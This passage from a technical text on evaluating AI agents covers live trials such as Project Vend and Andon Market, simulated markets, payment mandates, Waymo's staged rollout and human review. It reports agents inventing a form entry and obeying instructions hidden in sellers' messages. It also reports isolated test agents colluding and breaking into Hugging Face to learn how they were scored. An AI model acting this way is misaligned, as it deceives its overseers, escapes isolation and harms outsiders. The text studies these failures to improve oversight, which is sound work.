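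### Changes between phases

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the agent received newer models, new instructions and better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes, according to Anthropic, was a rule that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Anthropic made many changes over the same months, and customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

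Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of a sale. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have recorded a clear success.

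The agent's reports were also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually $12,350.80. Even a small error like this is a reason to take a trial's results from payment records instead of from the agent.

In the most instructive near miss, an employee asked about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief-executive agent offered terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the January market price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead. At a market price of $1.65, the shop would have owed $400, and its possible loss had no limit. A limit on purchases would not have prevented this, because entering such a contract involves no purchase.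 The agents cancelled the contract after another employee told them it would be illegal under a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Evaluators therefore have to limit what an agent can agree to as well as what it can pay.

When employees lost interest in tricking the agent, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. They talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The agent had become better at honest business, as the office's improving profits showed, but it was still easy to exploit.

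In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, candles and gifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. By September, $60,000 remained and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 difference may have gone into stock and fittings that still have value.

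Luna's budget is capped at $100,000, but Andon Labs could lose more because the lease continues if the agent runs out of money, and the company employs the shop's workers on guaranteed pay. The guaranteed pay protects the workers by moving the risk to the evaluator.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna's failure to keep track of its policy is consistent with the Vending-Bench simulation, which had already shown that agents can become incoherent over long runs.

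Luna also made errors about the physical shop, repeatedly mistaking a fixed electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. According to Slashdot, the clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt as though he were running the store. The shop's revenue reflects the combined work of Luna, the clerks and Andon Labs.

Evaluators can use experience from live trials to build simulations. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' real businesses into repeatable tests. But once a new agent departs from the record, a simulator still has to invent the rest of the conversation, because the record doesn't show how the customer would have responded to a different offer.

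### A simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates hundreds of agents trading with each other, which a live trial with one shop cannot show. Some represent customers who want a meal or a home repair, and others represent businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. Because the researchers specify what every customer wants and what every business sells, they can calculate how good each purchase was, which is rarely possible in a real market.

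The models tended to accept the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. Some models also fell for false credentials or for instructions that dishonest sellers hid in their messages.

In this simulated market, a transaction ends with the payment, so there are no cold meals, refund requests or bank disputes. The simulated customers also don't change their minds or come back the next day to press for a better deal. Developers can therefore use the simulation to find a bias in how agents choose, but not to estimate how much money a business would lose through complaints and refunds. Anthropic has tried a marketplace with real goods and money, called Project Deal, which is one of the three trials covered in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

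### Testing the authority to pay

An evaluator can test much of a payment system before any money moves. Payment companies provide sandbox cards, test card numbers that produce a chosen result, such as an approval, refusal or dispute. If a card fails, the agent should report the problem rather than try another card it found in an old email. The evaluator can also withhold a confirmation to see whether the agent pays twice, as agents often did in UndoBench. A sandbox cannot show how a real bank's fraud checks will treat the agent or how long a real seller will take to issue a refund.

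The system also has to establish that the user authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with mandates, which are digital statements signed cryptographically so that any later change can be detected. A user who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as a price limit, and the agent buys within them. The bank and the card network receive a payment mandate showing that an agent took part.

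Evaluators should test mandates with purchases that ought to fail:

- The seller adds a 30-dollar delivery charge after the user has signed.
- The agent presents a mandate for one purchase twice.
- The agent uses a mandate after it has expired.
- Two sessions use the same mandate at the same moment.

The seller's or payment company's system has to reject transactions outside the agent's mandate. If only the agent's own software checks the mandate, a fault in that software could let them through.

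A valid mandate shows that the user accepted certain terms, but the agent can still make a bad choice within them. If a scientist signs for "buffer solution, under 200 dollars", the agent can buy the wrong concentration for 150 dollars and every signature will still be valid. The scientist could catch the mistake in a cart mandate, but only by reading it carefully.

When a purchase goes wrong, the seller may refund it. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the card's bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. Refunds and chargebacks both belong in the third grade of reversibility, compensated but not undone. Suppose the agent orders the wrong enzyme for 400 dollars, and the patient sample that needed the enzyme spoils the next day. A refund returns the 400 dollars but not the sample. If the agent also sent the supplier the patient's name, the supplier still has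 it after the refund. Evaluators should therefore record missed deadlines and disclosed data separately from money lost.

There seems to be no public figure yet for how often agents' purchases in 2026 deployments lead to errors or disputes. Anthropic's accounts of Project Vend describe individual mistakes and changes in discounts and refunds, but do not give the number of errors per hundred sales. A dispute rate would depend on how long purchases are tracked. If 1,000 purchases produce 5 disputes in the first week and a total of 12 within three months, a one-week trial would report a rate of 0.5% instead of 1.2%. The rate would also exclude mistakes that the buyer never notices or that the seller refunds without a dispute.

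### Open-world evaluations

Live trials can involve tasks other than running a shop. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a test on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, where evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its records. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.

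Some researchers argue that standard benchmarks can mislead in both directions. Developers can train a model on anything precise enough to score automatically, so a high score may overstate the model's usefulness. A low score may only mean that a website's check for human users blocked the agent. Evaluators who run a single expensive task can remove such obstacles and find out what the agent can do at its best. This gives companies and governments early warning of abilities that may soon become cheap and common.

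In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The coding was easier than the rest of the task, which included handling security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through human review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

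The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission. The rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Kapoor and colleagues had set the agent to check every five minutes, or 2,880 times in ten days. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400, so a budget for a live trial has to cover the fees for using the model as well as the agent's purchases.

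The agent made two errors. It lost track of login details the team had already given it and had to ask for help. It also entered a made-up phone number on Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, which the team discovered only when it read the records later. These two errors don't include faults in the app itself, which has a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot in its store listing. Apple's approval shows that the app met the store's requirements, but it is a weak measure of quality.

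The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They reasoned that a capable model might guess it was in a test anyway, and that knowing this would not enable it to publish an app. This reasoning is sound for measuring ability, but less sound for measuring honesty. The researchers suspect that what they told the agent may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

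Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs before the real attempt. Their two dry runs exposed faults in the software around the agent, which they fixed before the main trial. Both runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so they could not test the review process. Setting up the accounts, the computer and the recording took about eight hours of work and $50.

The researchers also advise evaluators to record when, why and how a person intervened. People stepped in five times during the app trial. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or the test's own software, such as a login prompt that only a person may answer and a crash of the program running the agent. Only the fifth, for lost login details, counted against the agent. Without this record, a reader might think the agent had worked alone for ten days, or blame it for all five interventions. Classifying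 interventions involves judgment, as the researchers acknowledge about the crash, so it helps that they also published the full records.

### What one run can establish

A single success proves little, because an agent that can publish an app in only one attempt out of 20 might happen to succeed in the one attempt that is observed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of reliability, and they suggest reporting success rates for a given budget where possible. They also accept that such trials cannot rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do.

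Whether one successful run is enough evidence depends on the decision. A company that wants an agent to publish its apps needs a high success rate, which one run cannot demonstrate. Apple needs to know whether spammers could flood its store, and a single success is enough reason for it to prepare. Even if only one attempt in 20 succeeded, a spammer who skipped the constant checking would pay about 500 dollars in model fees for each published app. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

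One invented payment account shows that the agent can make this error and that the shop needs a safeguard against it. A month without one would be weak evidence that the error is rare. A longer run adds more decisions, but they are not independent, because the agent keeps the same memory and deals with many of the same customers throughout.

Readers should also ask how many attempts went unreported. A developer who runs ten trials and describes only the best one shows that success is possible but makes it look more likely than it is. Announcing the task, the budget and the number of runs in advance would prevent this.

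### Harm to outsiders

A loss cap protects the person paying for the trial but not people outside it. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project that gives several agents open-ended goals and internet access, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Each email costs the sender almost nothing, so a loss cap would not have stopped them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend automated monitoring during the trial to catch such actions.

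A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for dangerous cybersecurity abilities broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that was not part of the test. An August 2026 report by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

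Consent is the clearest difference between this case and Project Vend. Anthropic's employees and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters knew they were dealing with an experimental agent and could stop whenever they liked, but Hugging Face had no such choice. Apple's position was in between. It received one ordinary submission through its normal process and learned about the experiment afterwards. Telling a company afterwards is not the same as getting its consent, though it does help the company prepare for the next case.

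Live trials can also affect job applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs needed a barista for a café, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. An applicant might leave another job because of such an offer. Evaluators should tell applicants they are dealing with an agent, and a person with the authority to honour the offer should guarantee it.

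Isolation has to work even if the agents try to get around it. Neither an instruction to stay inside the environment nor a spending limit isolates an agent. Before a risky test, engineers can check the isolation as they would check a staging copy's, by trying to reach outside systems from within. They should also check whether the agents can reach each other, since agents that can communicate may combine their efforts.

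Evaluators also need to work out who will be liable for any harm before they start. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI...* Whatever the court decides, an organisation running a live trial should name a contact for outsiders, keep enough money or insurance to compensate them, and give a person a way to stop every agent at once. If the possible harm to people who have not agreed to the test is too large to compensate, the evaluator should run the test on an isolated copy, even though it will be less realistic.

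## Staged rollouts

A small live trial ends when the budget or the time runs out. In a staged rollout, a good result gives the agent more authority, so the developer has to decide in advance what counts as good enough and what happens if later results are worse. Most rollouts follow some version of these five stages:

| Stage | What evaluators measure | Who bears the risk | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
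| Offline replay | The agent's decisions in recorded situations | The developer, who can lose only time and computing costs | Few serious errors on a fixed set of past cases |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements with whoever is in control, on live inputs | Nobody new, because the agent's decisions have no effect | Reviewers have examined the disagreements and found few costly errors |
| Action under supervision | Interventions, and what would have happened without them | The supervisor and anyone nearby | A set amount of work with few enough necessary interventions |
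| Unsupervised action in a narrow setting | Errors, losses and recovery times | The first users, and bystanders who never agreed to take part | A set amount of work with few enough errors |
| Expansion | The same rates, counted separately for each new place, task or group of users | The public | Nothing ends it for good, but bad results send the agent back a stage |

Offline replay can cover events that nobody would stage. Waymo, a driverless-car company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

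A raw count of interventions in the third stage can misstate how often the agent needed help. A cautious supervisor takes over in situations the agent would have handled, and an inattentive one misses errors that happen to do no harm. Evaluators can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate which ones were necessary.

### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, a person or an older system makes every real decision, so the record shows only the results of those decisions. Suppose a driving agent would have braked for a cyclist, but the human driver steered around the cyclist instead. The recording doesn't show whether a van behind would have hit the car if it had braked. Offline replay has the same flaw, so the Chandler study had to simulate everything that happened after Waymo's software departed from the original driver's path.

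Even a small rate of disagreement matters over a long task. If an agent independently disagrees with the human at 2% of steps, the chance that it would have followed the recorded path for all 50 steps of a task is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. In the other 64% of tasks, the later part of the record describes a situation the agent would not have been in.

Shadow mode also hides how an agent's small errors can add up. An agent that steers five centimetres too far to the right every second would soon hit the kerb if it were driving. In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the agent starts each second from a good position and its errors don't accumulate.

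A high rate of agreement is weak evidence. If the laboratory agent agrees with the purchasing staff on 990 of 1,000 orders, the other ten may include the only order that could have ruined an experiment. The staff may also have been wrong about some of the ten. Showing reviewers both decisions without telling them which was the agent's is a fairer check.

When several options are acceptable, the older system can choose among them at random. Evaluators can then use importance sampling to estimate how the agent's choices would have turned out. They multiply each recorded result by π(*a*|*x*)/*p*(*a*|*x*), where *p*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the older system chose action *a* in situation *x*, and π(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the agent would choose it. The average of the weighted results is the estimate for the agent.

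Suppose the older system sends a random 10% of orders to a second approved supplier, and the agent would send all of them there. Of 1,000 recorded orders, about 100 went to the second supplier, so each of those counts ten times in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, but it is based on only 100 orders. If the older system never used the second supplier, the record contains no information about it. The method is also useless for braking, because nobody should choose at random whether to brake for a cyclist. For actions like that, the evaluator can learn the consequences only from a simulator or the next stage.

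### A numerical gate

A gate between two stages needs a permitted exposure, which is the amount of work the agent may do, and a stopping threshold, which is the number of errors that ends the stage. Suppose the laboratory will accept one costly error per 1,000 orders. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, it places *n* orders, and the laboratory stops the stage at error number *c* + 1, the chance of passing is approximately

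$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\frac{e^{-np}(np)^k}{k!}$$

The table shows three gates that an acceptable agent would pass about 92% of the time:

| Permitted orders | The stage stops at | Chance that an agent with the acceptable rate passes | Chance that an agent with twice that rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | the 6th error | 92% | 45% |
| 10,000 | the 15th error | 92% | 10% |
| 20,000 | the 27th error | 92% | 1% |

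The first gate is little use, since an agent that is twice as bad as the laboratory will accept passes it almost half the time. The second is much better, but the agent may make 15 errors before the laboratory stops it. Those errors would cost $6,000 in total if a typical error wastes $400, or $750,000 if it ruins samples worth $50,000.

Stopping at the first error limits the damage but makes the gate less informative. Over 1,000 orders, an agent with the acceptable error rate would pass only 37% of the time, and one with twice that rate would pass 14% of the time. This kind of gate therefore suits errors that are frequent, and minor enough that the developer can let several happen and count them. For severe errors, the zero-failure bound requires far more exposure than most developers can manage, so they have to rely on limiting the agent's powers and on evidence from other tests.

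Repeated attempts weaken any gate. If a developer makes a change that doesn't help and tries the second gate again, the bad agent gets another 10% chance to pass. Over three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 28%.

### Waymo's expansion

Driverless cars have the longest public record of a staged rollout. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then with an empty driver's seat and only employees as passengers. It next opens the service to people on an interest list, and finally to anyone with the app. In Houston, the company began taking riders from its list in February 2026, carried more than 100,000 of them, and opened the service to everyone in August.

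The early stages of Waymo's rollout were small. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By the end of June 2026, their total across five metropolitan areas was 271.3 million miles. The software drives the cars and can send requests for advice to remote staff.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. These are the results for all five areas:

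| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they cover only the chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not errors in the benchmark or in how Waymo classifies crashes.

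The third row rests on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category, and marks it as unknown if the report isn't available in time. Three more crashes in this category would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which would still be large.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applied to a fleet with no deaths, regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve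 Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need to drive about a billion miles before anyone could know how its fatality rate compares.

### Independent checks on the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash rate. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

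Compared with human drivers, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven too little for a reliable estimate. Waymo had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but it had only three such crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to 269% more.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to the estimate within one city. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71, a reduction of 90%. Teoh and colleagues found rates of 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for humans, a reduction of 76%. They covered the wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Across all cities, the two methods give similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

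Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody aboard. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect for all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang compared only the severity of crashes, so the study did not measure how often driverless cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is as large as its reduction in injuries.

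Independent researchers also depend on descriptions that the operators write. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. The readers at IIHS may have been harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of text.

Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and hired cars, but Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects this claim. The whole record contains only about three serious crashes, so a small change in what counts as serious could change the rate a lot. Waymo says no public data is good enough for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

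Other companies don't publish their mileage, so even a basic comparison of crash rates is impossible. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Without that monitoring, there is no sound basis for deciding whether to move to the next stage.

### Faults that crash rates missed

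Waymo tested on freeways for years before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes what followed. The company paused the rides in May 2026 after problems with construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It then resumed service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

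California barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car, which returns freeway driving to the supervised stage. Waymo has to show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can leave that stage.

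According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, so the rollout would have passed a gate that counted only crashes. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it would not have revealed the problem either. Gates therefore also need to count dangerous near misses and rule violations, and to treat each new type of road as a new setting.

A software fix should have to pass its own test before wide release. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing, and the company finished installing a software correction on 17 November 2025. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* lists further violations after that date, including one in January 2026. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims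 Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to the regulators, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was in place, though Waymo reported no collisions.

These cases also show that a fault can affect a whole fleet, whereas one person's misreading of a closed lane doesn't make other drivers misread it. Every Waymo runs much the same software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Millions of miles from thousands of Waymos are therefore weaker evidence than the same miles from thousands of independent drivers, at least for situations that most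 of those miles never included.

### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had reached the expansion stage when its rollout collapsed. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

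A human driver might not have avoided the first impact. Dragging the woman was a separate failure, because any attentive driver would have stayed still until they knew where she was. A test that ends at the collision cannot detect this error, so evaluators should continue the test until the car is safely parked. They should include cases where a person is under or beside the car and cases where a sensor has been damaged.

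Cruise's response also failed. Its first public account said the car stopped after the impact. Neither that account nor its first written report to the federal regulator mentioned the dragging. According to a review Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff tried to show officials the full video but had connection problems, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

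Nobody outside Cruise could say whether its driving had been better or worse than average. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a rate without mileage. A regulator who decides when a rollout can expand has to rely on what the operator discloses, so an operator that conceals a serious incident has failed a condition of the stage, whatever its crash rate. Regulators could rehearse an incident with the operator before expansion and check how quickly they receive the complete recording.

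### Robots in factories and warehouses

A factory is a good narrow setting because the employer controls the parts, the lighting and the people nearby. But public evidence from factories is much more limited than the evidence on driverless cars, and nearly all of it comes from the companies that make or use the robots.

Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The company calls this a proof of concept, and the success rate is self-reported.

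Over an eight-hour shift of 1,000 picks, a robot with a 96% success rate fails 40 times on average, or once every 12 minutes. If the failures are independent, most shifts would have between 28 and 52. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the fixes take an average of 80 minutes per shift. To average one failure per shift, the robot would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

The true rate could also differ from the measured one. If the 96% came from 100 picks, the 95% confidence interval would run from 90% to 98%, which means between about 16 and 98 failures per shift. The harm also depends on the kind of failure. A robot that misses a part and tries again loses a few seconds, while one that packs the wrong part may cause a fault that nobody finds until the car is on the road.

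In November 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure reported on its robots' eleven months of work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots' task was to move sheet-metal parts from a rack to a welding fixture. Figure said they ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. In April 2025, *Fortune* had reported that, according to BMW, only one robot was doing this work at a time.

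The company's performance measures include correct placement in more than 99% of loads and no human interventions per shift, but counts of failed loads and interventions would be more informative. At three parts per load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, so a 99% success rate would allow up to 300 failed loads, or roughly one every four hours of running time.

Reports on warehouse robots mostly give the total number of items handled. Agility Robotics announced in 2025 that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. *Stow* (Hudson et al., 2025) describes an Amazon robot that had placed more than 500,000 items on crowded fabric shelves, at about human speed and packing density. A large total shows that a robot can keep working, but calculating its failure rate also requires the number of errors and rescues.

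Dyna Robotics came closer to a complete record in a 2025 demonstration, reporting that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That implies about five failures. The demonstration was a single run on soft, harmless objects. A factory could report the same figures for every shift, along with the time lost and any damage.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

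Engineers have also let learned controllers run live cooling equipment. These controllers use reinforcement learning or related methods to learn from recorded results which settings lower energy use. Cooling suits a staged rollout because temperatures usually change over minutes, so the ordinary controller has time to take over.

Google began in 2016 with a system that recommended settings for its data centres, which human operators then applied. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Gasparik, Gamble and Gao describe the next stage, in which the software controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings that met the safety constraints. It discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. The local control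 system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the ordinary control rules took over if the software failed or broke a constraint.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the data centres' own past performance when direct control launched, and about 30% better nine months later. A mild season, a change in computing load or a repaired pump could explain part of the improvement, although Google measured energy per unit of cooling, which removes some of the effect of load.

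*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes a stronger comparison, which DeepMind and Google made in two commercial buildings. They alternated control between the agent and the existing rule-based controller and compared energy use under similar conditions. The agent saved about 9% in one building and 13% in the other. These savings are smaller than those in Google's data centers, but the sites and baseline controllers were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the fairer comparison alone.

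Switching between controllers has its own weakness because buildings store heat. Suppose the agent lets a building warm by one degree before its turn ends. The agent saves energy, and the ordinary controller then uses extra energy to cool the building. Both effects make the agent look more efficient than it is. Evaluators can reduce this error by using longer turns, ignoring the first hours after each switch, and checking that both controllers leave the building at the same temperature.

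In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues trained a controller entirely on past records and then let it run air-cooling units in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any safety or operating constraint. A controller that averaged one violation every four weeks could still run that long without one, so the fallback remains necessary.

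### Gradual software release

Software companies release most large changes gradually. A company might give a new version to 1% of its users, compare their error rate with everyone else's, and then move to 10%, 50% and 100%. If the new version does worse, engineers switch the first group back. If the first 1% is 100,000 users with one session each per day, a bug that crashes one session in 100 would cause about 1,000 crashes on the first day, and the company would notice before the bug reached the other 99%.

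A staged rollout can miss rare harms, as a simulated deployment can. If an agent deletes something irreplaceable for one user in a million, a release to 100,000 people would probably not reveal it, but a full release to 10 million would produce about ten such losses.

A staged rollout misses delayed harms when its stages are too short. If an agent wrongly cancels a company's insurance, the company may not complain until it makes a claim a year later. If each stage lasts a day, the agent will reach every customer long before the first complaint. A developer can make each stage longer than the expected delay, or look for an earlier sign, such as the cancellation itself.

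Some harms appear only when a change reaches everyone. If 1% of laboratories use an agent that reorders a reagent whenever the price drops, the supplier may not notice. If all of them do, they may empty the warehouse within minutes, and a hospital may be unable to buy what it needs. Comparing the first 1% with the rest would have shown no difference, because any shortage would affect both groups.

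In June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage caused by a fault that a staged rollout had missed. According to the company's incident report, engineers had released new code region by region from 29 May, as they were supposed to. The faulty part of the code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy data, and none arrived during the release, so the rollout did not test it. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and the program that approves requests crashed worldwide.

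Changes to data and instructions therefore need staged rollouts, as changes to code do. A developer who releases a new version of an agent to one site at a time, but updates the instructions for all sites at once, could still make every agent fail together. Google's report also says that the new code lacked a switch to keep it off by default. With that switch, engineers could have turned on the new check in a few places first and deliberately given it the blank fields there.

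## Human approval and intervention

At any stage of a rollout, a developer can also have people check what the agent does. A person may approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it if necessary, or respond when the agent asks for help.

| | What the person sees | How long they have | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action the agent wants to take, sometimes with a preview | As long as the task can wait | The agent does not act |
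| Supervision | The agent's work as it happens | From the first sign of trouble until the harm is done | The agent carries on |
| Help on request | A question, with the images or data the agent sends | Until waiting causes trouble of its own | The agent waits or takes a safe default action |

An agent that needs approval stops if the person overseeing it falls asleep, but a supervised agent carries on with nobody watching. An agent that asks for help needs a fallback in case nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request for help goes unanswered.

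### The reviewer's error rates

An evaluator should test the human reviewer along with the agent. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer stops. Each review also takes time.

Suppose the laboratory agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them harmful, and a scientist spends 15 seconds on each. The reviews take 15,000 seconds, or 4 hours and 10 minutes, and can stop at most one harmful action. If *N* is the number of requests, *h* the number of harmful ones, *t* the time per review and *d* the detection rate, then

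$$\text{average attention per catch} = \frac{N\,t}{h\,d}$$

A scientist who rejected 3% of requests at random would have a 3% chance of stopping the harmful one, and would also block about 30 harmless ones.

Real reviewers approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the laboratory's requests. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

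Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. At these detection rates, the laboratory's reviews would be very expensive:

| Reviewer | Chance of stopping the harmful request | Average attention per catch |
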